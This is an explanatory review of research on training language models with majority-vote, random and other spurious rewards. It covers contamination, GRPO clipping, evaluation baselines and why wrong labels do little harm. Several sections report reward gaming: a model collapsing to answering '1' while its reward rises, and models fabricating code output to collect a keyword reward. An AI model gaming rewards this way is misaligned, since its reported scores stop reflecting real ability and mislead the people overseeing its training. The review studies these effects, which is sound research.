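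One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested majority-vote rewards alongside several others. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 27.1 points, from a baseline of 49.4%. But Chandak and colleagues cite a baseline of 64.3% for the same model before this training, from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Measured from that baseline, the gain is 12.2 points. The same correction would cut TTRL's gain for this model on MATH-500 from 36.7 points to 19.1.

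A reader commenting on the critique pointed out that these subtractions combine scores from different evaluation setups. A better setup might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, and leave the gain unchanged. The reader suggested evaluating the untrained and trained models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They also accepted the reader's milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, though the claims had not been shown to be false.

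Shao and colleagues' own appendix contains stronger evidence. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
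| Meaningless placeholder text in Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text added 19.4 points without any training, but Shao and colleagues caution that random text doesn't always help. A higher share of readable answers can't explain all of the differences, because the short label raised accuracy while lowering that share.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with the chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks text as a conversation. Qwen's base models had not trained on the template and scored much lower with it than without it. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template largely raised its accuracy to the level that the untrained model reached without it.

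Training may still improve accuracy beyond what a good prompt achieves alone. Shao and colleagues repeated some of their training runs with different prompts, and the runs with the first, second and fourth prompts in the table ended at similar accuracy. A better prompt therefore reduces the measured gain mainly by raising the starting score. The majority-vote run, which used the default prompt, ended at 76.5%, about 8 points above the best untrained score.

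### Learning to finish an answer

Long responses may also have lowered the starting scores in TTRL. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started with a lower score on the easiest MATH-500 questions than on level 3, and its responses to the easiest questions averaged about 2,300 tokens before training and 620 after. The untrained model may often have reached TTRL's limit of 3,072 tokens per response, or kept writing after it had solved the problem.

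A rough calculation shows how much cutting off responses at the length limit could matter. If complete solutions were as long before training as after it, and all the rest ran to the limit and scored zero, the average lengths imply that about 70% of level 1 responses were incomplete before training. About 87% of the complete ones would have been correct, which is higher than the 71.2% accuracy after training. On level 5, about 37% would have been incomplete and 35% of the complete ones correct, compared with 39.2% accuracy after training.

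On these assumptions, learning to finish could explain nearly all of the improvement. But this estimate is inferred from averages rather than from a count of cut-off responses. The model may have finished mainly on easier questions, and the parser may have found correct answers in responses that then continued to the length limit. Running the untrained model with a longer limit would test this explanation directly.

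An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports the idea that rambling lowered these models' scores. They gave a reward of 1 to any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times, whether or not its answer was correct. This improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC but did little for other models or made them worse.

Length limits are less likely to explain the gains of models tested with much higher limits. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, TTRL raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, or about five more of the 30 questions. The model gained only 1.3 points on MATH-500, where it started at 89.6%.

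### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five rewards, keeping the other settings the same. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, and trained on a separate set of mathematics questions, not the test. The rewards were:

- a gold reward, for matching the correct answer;
- a majority reward, for matching the most common of 64 answers that the model had given before training;
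- an incorrect reward, for matching the majority answer, using only questions where that answer was wrong;
- a random reward, which each rollout had a 50% chance of receiving;
- a format reward, for putting any answer in the box that the prompt asked for.

A co-author announced the first results shortly before the paper appeared, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The paper's figures are different. All gains are in percentage points on MATH-500, and the last column adds the paper's gains to the starting score of 49.4%:

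| Reward | Gain, first announcement | Gain, paper | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 24.6 | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority | 23.2 | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | 21.2 | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | 15.8 | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | 19.8 | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Gold labels rank first and majority votes second in both versions, but format and random rewards swap places. The exact size of the gains is therefore uncertain, although the main result is the same. A large improvement on this model is weak evidence that the reward contained information about the right answers.

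The majority reward beat the random reward by 5.7 points and the incorrect reward by 3.0. On 500 questions, a difference of 3 points between two runs could easily be chance. The 13.3-point advantage over the format reward is much larger, so the majority reward did more than teach the model to box its answers.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, the model wrote code and predicted the output without running it in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. It was correct in 60.9% of those responses but only 28.0% of the others. Forcing every response to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. During training, the incorrect, random and format rewards all made code more common.

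The majority reward increased code use, but less than the format and incorrect rewards did. Before training, the model used code on 325 of the 500 questions. After 150 steps, it used code on 362 with the majority reward, 466 with the format reward and 430 with the incorrect reward. With gold labels the number fell to 237, while accuracy on solutions without code improved. The majority reward therefore seems to have worked partly, but not entirely, by encouraging the model to use code.

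### How a random reward can train a model

A random reward raises each response's probability as often as it lowers it, so on average it should change nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute its effect to clipping, the rule that limits how far one GRPO update can move a token's probability. With their limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 would be clipped only above 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token at 0.02 is clipped above 0.024. Behaviors the model already favors can therefore become more likely with less restriction than rare ones, which improves accuracy only if the favored behaviors tend to produce correct answers.

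When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model initially preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. A surprising result may therefore come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead describes the effect of clipped training with random rewards as mainly a change in entropy.

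The first version of *Spurious Rewards* emphasised that training could bring out useful reasoning learned earlier, but did not settle how. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasise clipping more and conclude that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect real improvement in capability.

### The same rewards on other model families

The rewards that ignored correctness nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tested two OLMo models, whose training data is public, and four Llama models. The OLMo models improved substantially only with gold labels.

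Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a similar comparison on one model from each of two families. These are their scores on MATH-500:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Gold | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Majority | 69.4% | 37.7% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% |
| Incorrect | 57.0% | 26.4% |
| Format | 55.3% | 31.5% |

The Llama results are the best evidence here that majority votes supply useful information. Majority votes raised accuracy by 5.2 points, almost as much as gold labels did, while random, incorrect and format rewards all reduced it. A tendency to improve under any reward therefore can't explain the gain.

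However, the starting scores cast doubt on the size of the gains. Zuo and colleagues measured 48.6% for the same untrained Llama model and 60.5% for the same untrained Qwen model. Even after training on majority votes, the Llama model scored about 11 points below their figure for the untrained model. The comparison between rewards is still informative because all the runs used the same evaluation, but the 5.2 points might disappear with a better prompt.

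Evidence on TTRL itself is mixed. Shao and colleagues ran the published code on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models, but with few exceptions failed to help the others. They kept the original settings and did not tune them extensively for the new models. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on MATH-500 for several models outside the Qwen family:

- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9% to 61.6%.
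- Mistral-Nemo rose from 40.8% to 51.0%.
- Ministral-8B, also from Mistral, rose from 52.4% to 57.8%.
- DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 42.3% to 52.4%.

These results make it unlikely that TTRL works only because of something peculiar to Qwen. But Zuo and colleagues did not train the same models with format or random rewards, so better formatting or shorter answers could still explain part of the gains. Lin and colleagues' rerun with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also produced less than half the original gain.

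### Questions the model can complete from memory

The web pages used to train language models can include benchmark questions and their solutions, a problem called contamination. To look for it, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the beginning of each question, without a chat template, and let them continue at temperature 0. They checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether it contained the correct answer.

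One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question from the same opening.

The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing 60% of it:

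| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two benchmarks appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so the zeros suggest that exact completion at this length is a sign of memorization. It is a less reliable sign when only a few words are missing. With 80% of each question visible, all three models completed 10% to 17% of the AIME 2025 questions, probably because the endings were predictable.

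Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had already seen much of the benchmark. It doesn't by itself show that training improved their scores by helping them recall those problems.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that leaked test data explains the gains from random rewards. On their account, the model already gave high probability to memorised solutions but low probability to the required answer format. Random rewards helped it learn the format, and clipping then favoured the memorised text. If they are right, memorised answers would also tend to win majority votes, which would make TTRL's labels more accurate on MATH-500 than on unfamiliar questions of the same difficulty.

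*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this argument by identifying layers of the network that appear to switch the model to recalling memorised answers. However, its mechanistic tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve.

### Arithmetic generated after the model's release

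Wu, Zhang and colleagues built RandomCalculation to test rewards on questions that no model could have memorised. A program generates the problems by combining whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

Many answers have long decimal expansions, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. The gold reward instead depends on how close the model's answer a is to the correct answer b:

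r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model gives 10.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.02 for the relative error, and receives 0.78.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for 5-step and 10-step calculations. The gold reward improved results steadily, until the model beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers brought at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer calculations. An inverted reward, which penalised correct answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

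Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of contamination, not mathematical ability. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new to the model. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with arithmetic.

The RandomCalculation experiments also tested only wrong majority votes, not ordinary ones. RandomCalculation would be a poor test of voting anyway, because two nearly correct decimals count as different answers. The results are therefore little evidence of whether TTRL or SRT would work on fresh questions.

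### Gains without memorised questions

*Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) offers a different explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that unreliable rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test data. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k.

Their main example is the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a collection of puzzles designed to depend little on background knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its questions exactly from partial text, but both often found a correct solution among several attempts. Training on other logic puzzles gave these scores on Operation:

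| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Gold | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Majority | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Format | 37.2% | 68.8% |

Random rewards almost doubled the Qwen model's score, so they can help without contamination. But majority votes hardly did better than random rewards on Qwen, and did slightly worse on Llama. One likely reason is that both models were very poor at the puzzles they trained on, so most majority labels were probably wrong.

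Training directly on the test questions gives voting a fairer trial. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran TTRL for 30 steps on each of three benchmarks. SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles that both models found very hard:

| Model and benchmark | Single solution, before | Single solution, after | Untrained model's vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 55.6% | 46.0% |
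| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 41.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 83.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

On Operation, single solutions from both trained models beat the untrained majority vote by about 10 points, on questions the models apparently hadn't memorised. This is good evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain TTRL's gains. Training with any reward, even a random one, might still have helped, and there was no random-reward run on the same test questions to check this. On MATH-500, the trained Llama model still scored below its majority vote from before training.

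Model-task alignment describes these results better than it predicts them. Llama counts as weakly aligned with mathematics under the hypothesis, yet it gained 8.7 points on MATH-500 from TTRL. Qwen counts as strongly aligned with another KOR-Bench section, Counterfactual, but it started there at 17.2% and lost 0.9 points from majority-vote training. Good performance before training seems to help, but pass@k doesn't reliably predict when majority-vote training will work.

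Random and incorrect rewards helped less on newer competition questions. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while gold labels added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected, gold labels had a clear advantage, and the changes from all the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. The largest of these gains equals between one and two more correct answers out of 30.

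In Lin and colleagues' rerun, training with TTRL on the test questions themselves raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the same contest by almost three questions but did not raise Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. The much larger gain for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret, because that model came out after the contest and its training data may have included the questions.

### Controls for a convincing test

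The studies so far have complementary gaps. Zuo and colleagues compared TTRL with the untrained model's vote and tested several families, but did not include format or random rewards. Shao and colleagues included both rewards, but did not compare the results with the untrained model's vote. A convincing experiment would combine these controls:

- **Tuned prompts and length limits.** The researchers should choose the untrained model's prompt, temperature and length limit on separate questions, and report how many responses end before giving an answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that both models should have the same computing budget, and that training can turn abstentions into confident guesses.
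- **A format reward.** This run should use the same questions, algorithm and number of steps as the majority-vote run, and reward any readable answer.
- **A random reward.** It measures what the algorithm does without information. Repeating the comparison without clipping would show whether the result depends on GRPO.
- **The untrained model's vote.** It should use at least as many samples as the training vote, with the tuned prompt. The trained model needs to beat it with single solutions to show more than sharpening, and with votes to show that its most common answers have improved.
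- **Several model families.** At least one should be a model that doesn't improve with format or random rewards, as Llama didn't on MATH-500.
- **Fresh questions.** They should postdate every model in the experiment and have short, exact answers so that votes can match. For TTRL, a second fresh set that the model never trains on would show whether the improvement transfers.
- **Several seeds.** Each reward needs repeated training runs, since averaging more answers from one trained model doesn't measure how much training itself varies.

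## Why training can improve when many majority labels are wrong

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority vote was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet the model's accuracy tripled. In R-Zero, a model kept improving in a round where about half of its labels were wrong. Better formatting may explain part of these gains, but not why the wrong labels, which reward mistakes, did so little harm.

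### The "lucky hit"

Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards, which they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong.

Suppose the correct answer to an AIME question is 204, and a model's eight rollouts end in these invented answers:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward with the majority label, 96 | Reward with the gold label, 204 |
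|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 204 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12, 45, 150, 310, 720 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, so label accuracy on this question is zero. But five of the eight rollouts get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 62.5%.

The gap was much wider on AIME 2024, where label accuracy was 37% and reward accuracy was 92% at the start of training. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers, so its wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label. Later in training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

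Lucky hits require wrong answers to differ from one another. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Only the last four get the right reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. If all 32 solutions shared a wrong answer, reward accuracy would be zero. Training makes answers agree more, so lucky hits should become rarer over time.

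### What a reward of zero for everything would score

High reward accuracy does not guarantee that the model learns from the rewards. On hard questions most solutions are wrong, so giving every solution a reward of zero would be mostly accurate. In the eight-answer example, these rewards would be 87.5% accurate, compared with 62.5% for the majority vote, but the model would learn nothing from them because every advantage would be zero.

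The majority reward is more accurate than a constant reward of zero by the winning answer's share of the vote when the label is right, and less accurate by that share when the label is wrong. Over a whole benchmark, it is therefore more accurate only if more than half of the solutions it rewards are correct.

Before training, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to AIME 2024 were correct, so giving every solution a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time. The majority reward was right 92% of the time, only five points better. Given the 16.6% vote share, this implies that roughly 65% of the rewarded solutions were correct, although only 37% of the labels were. This is possible because correct majorities tend to have more votes than wrong ones, and so more rewarded solutions.

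This estimate is uncertain, however, because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% at temperature 0.6 but sampled at 1.0 in training. If the true figure was closer to the 6.7% that Mehrish and Vascon measured for the same model, giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct 93% of the time, and the majority reward would have had no advantage.

As Zuo and colleagues also argue, a weaker model can get more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes and spreads them over more different answers. But more accurate rewards don't necessarily mean that the model will learn more. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave scattered answers to AIME 2025, so nearly all the zero rewards it received must have been correct, yet its accuracy stayed at 0% in Lin and colleagues' rerun.

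### What the positive rewards teach

In the eight-answer example, GRPO with the majority label gives each of the two rollouts that end in 96 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. With the gold label, the correct rollout would get +2.65 and the others −0.38. Both updates suppress the five scattered wrong answers, but the one with the majority label also reinforces the shared mistake and suppresses the only correct solution.

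*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) notes that scattered answers also make each positive reward stronger, because GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage. If only two of 32 rollouts share the most common answer, each gets an advantage of +3.87, even though both may be wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a measure that gives no credit to a constant zero:

J = (share of correct solutions rewarded) − (share of wrong solutions rewarded)

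In a mathematical model of GRPO, accuracy on a question rises if J is positive and falls if it is negative. Accuracy also rose or fell with the sign of J in an experiment that corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python programs.

Giving every answer a reward of zero yields J = 0, and a correct label yields J = 1. In the eight-answer example, the vote rewards two of the seven wrong answers but not the one correct answer, so J is about −0.29. Considered alone, each question with a wrong majority should therefore push the model away from the correct answer, however many lucky hits it produces.

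Training can succeed even when positive rewards are unreliable. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 with ordinary majority rewards, and pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 20.2%. Yet in the last four updates, only 61.4% of the rewards were correct, while giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 80% of the time.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC. Over the whole run, 48% of the positive rewards went to wrong solutions, yet pass@1 rose from 12.4% to 49.5%. Training with gold labels raised it to 88.2%, so the wrong rewards still greatly reduced the gain. Some of them had no effect, because the 48% includes groups where every rollout gave the same answer and the advantages were therefore zero.

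### One update for many questions

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because a model uses the same parameters for every question. Training calculates a gradient for each question, which is the direction to change the parameters to make rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. It then adds up the gradients for all the questions in the batch and updates the parameters once.

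Wilson and colleagues found that nearly all of the change in a model's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, and 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a batch of 64.

These percentages understate the share because the measure grows with the square of the step. A step ten times as large produces about 100 times the change. On a linear scale, 0.38% corresponds to about 6%.

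The share also depends heavily on batch size. With 16 questions per step, as in SRT, the share was 0.9% and 3.4% for the Qwen3 models but 26% for the Llama model. A wrong label can therefore affect its own question considerably when batches are small.

Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. They calculated that a small update based on majority votes across the whole batch would still make correct solutions more likely on 82% of these questions. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which contributed almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

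### When label errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the gold update, meaning the one that the same responses would produce with gold labels. They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_mv = (1 − β)G_gold + E

where G_mv and G_gold are the two updates and E is at right angles to the gold update. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

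Random errors in the rewards mostly shrink the training update. If each gold reward has an independent 20% chance of flipping from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, the update on average points in the same direction and keeps 60% of its length. The flips also add noise, but this noise is uncorrelated across questions.

If the gradients that correct labels would produce share a direction and the errors from wrong labels don't, a large enough batch makes the errors small compared with the signal. Unrelated errors add up like a random walk. After 100 one-metre steps in random directions, a walker is typically about 10 metres from the start. If every step also includes a drift of 20 centimetres to the north, the drift adds 20 metres. After 10,000 steps, the random part amounts to about 100 metres and the drift to two kilometres.

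Wilson and colleagues write this condition in terms of alignment, the average similarity in direction between pairs of questions. Let ρ_g be the alignment of the gold gradients and ρ_e that of the label errors. If a batch has B questions and a fraction ε of them have wrong labels, then

R² = ε(s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and a gold gradient. If ρ_e is zero, misdirection approaches zero once B is much larger than 1/ρ_g, even if most labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, misdirection never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), no matter how large the batch.

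For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02. The formula gives these values of R:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With 16 questions, it hardly matters whether the errors are related. With 4,096, unrelated errors have almost no effect on the update, but shared errors still add a component half as long as the gold update.

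This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that more rollouts can't correct the most common answer when it is wrong. Their upper bound on the trained model's error includes every wrong label in full, even if some errors cancel. It therefore doesn't imply that every wrong label will do damage.

### Comparing the updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested whether majority-vote errors are unrelated by sampling 16 responses per question from five models and calculating a gradient for each response. Changing the reward only changes how much weight each response gets, so they could compare majority-vote and gold updates on the same responses.

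They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two gold updates from different questions don't match perfectly. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into random halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. They then corrected for the noise that comes from using a limited number of questions:

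c = X / √(YZ)

Here X is the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates from different halves, Y is the cosine between two gold updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The result estimates how similar the two kinds of update would be in a very large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold and gold | Majority and gold | Corrected cosine |
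|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected cosine was 1 within its margin of error for all five models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote errors were no more aligned across questions than gradients from a random reward. Gold gradients were roughly 30 to 60 times more aligned than the errors.

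The comparison leaves out questions on which the model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, because they have no gold gradient. Majority voting can still produce an update on the all-wrong questions if the wrong answers differ. When Wilson and colleagues included the omitted questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A set like AIME has many questions that a small model never solves, so the extra misdirection could matter more there.

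The two updates may also agree partly because both train the model to finish and box its answer. Both rewards give zero to a response without a readable answer, and about a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had none at the start of training. Wilson and colleagues didn't compare the two rewards with a format reward, which would have shown how much of the agreement formatting explains.

### Random errors and shared errors

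Flipping gold rewards on purpose separates the number of errors from their pattern. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped some rewards at random. In a second test, they flipped about the same number by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. These are the corrected cosines with the gold update:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
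|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flips by the length rule favored short responses on every question, so their effects added up, and with about 30% of rewards flipped, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Ordinary majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same responses, and its update had a corrected cosine of 0.997 with the gold update.

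Full training runs also suggest that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals using deliberately faulty rewards. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rewarding every response that contained the word "python" ruined both models, which learned to write code and make up the code's output. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage. The models added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and their accuracy levelled off below what correct rewards achieved.

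Majority-vote errors can also become shared during training, even if they looked unrelated at the start. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of the five models whose errors had looked unrelated before training, gradually came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

### Repairs on held-out problems

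If training on one question improves answers to others, it should correct some wrong majority answers on problems the model never trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards, using 256 questions per step and 16 responses to each. The vote was correct on about a third of the training questions, both at the start and after 20 steps.

They then tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, those at level 5, with 64 samples per problem:

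| Majority answer | Before training | Changed after 20 steps | Changes expected from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 problems | 13 became right (19.7%) | 7.3% |
| Right | 68 problems | 3 became wrong (4.4%) | 12.7% |

The last column shows how often the majority answer differed between two sets of 32 samples from the trained model. Repairs were almost three times as common as resampling would explain, and new errors were less common. Only three of the 134 problems closely matched a training question, and leaving them out made little difference.

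TTRL provides similar evidence, although it trains on the test questions. Wilson and colleagues read Zuo and colleagues' results as showing that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only strengthened each question's existing majority answer, maj@64 would have stayed about the same.

Neither result proves that the models learned better mathematics. In the matching run with gold labels, the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. In a second majority-vote run, the share reached 87% by step ten. Responses without a readable answer are left out of the vote, so learning to finish an answer could change which answer wins.

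### Gold labels still gave better votes

Although the updates pointed in nearly the same direction, gold labels produced a better model than majority labels. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's maj@64 on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with gold labels. The gain with majority labels was only about a quarter of the gain with gold labels.

For single solutions, the gains were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with gold labels. Majority-vote training mainly made the model more consistent and did less to change its most common answers.

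One possible reason is that small errors build up over many updates. Wilson and colleagues compared the label errors from nine consecutive steps and found them slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients. The total error grew in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.594. The exponent was 0.540 when they randomised the signs of the errors to imitate a random walk, and 0.762 for gold gradients. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than in a random walk, but it isn't clear whether this explains the whole gap in the vote.

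The training evidence is also narrow. It comes from one Qwen model, with two runs per reward, and Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps in detail. Those steps drew at most 5,120 questions from a pool of 29,000, so the model had little chance to see the same wrong label repeatedly. TTRL, by contrast, goes through the same 30 AIME questions 80 times. Wilson and colleagues warn that repeating questions may let errors accumulate, so their results don't fully explain TTRL's well-known AIME gains.

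### Training only on questions with wrong majorities

He, Zuo and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They sampled 64 solutions per question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and selected 32 training questions on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model only on these questions, taking a new majority vote over eight rollouts at each step.

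In the first few steps, one or two of the 32 votes happened to be correct. After 100 steps, none were, and the model was settling on its wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and the 2023 AMC problems improved anyway, although the paper shows this only as curves and doesn't give the size of the gains.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of questions changes the model's answers to those questions without changing its general behavior much. When they trained on an ordinary set of 32 questions, the model's output distribution moved only about half as far from its starting point as it did with 512 questions. This may explain why the model didn't get worse on other problems, but not why it improved.

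Wilson and colleagues' measurements offer a possible explanation. On questions with wrong majorities, the majority-vote gradients for Qwen3-4B-Base were still aligned with one another, though their errors were not. This alignment may come from the zeros correctly given to wrong answers, including unreadable answers and isolated wrong ones. If so, lucky hits matter because what the model learns from them carries over to other questions, even when the label is wrong.

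He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six single questions. The reward was the model's confidence in a whole solution, not a majority vote, and the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong. In these runs, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously answered incorrectly. With only one question in the batch, errors from different questions could not cancel out. However, those two problems were easy to correct, since training on either of them with the same confidence reward had also corrected it in an earlier test.

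All of these experiments used Qwen models, which often improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding incorrect answers helped Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 but harmed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on wrong majorities alone may therefore help only models that benefit from almost any reward.

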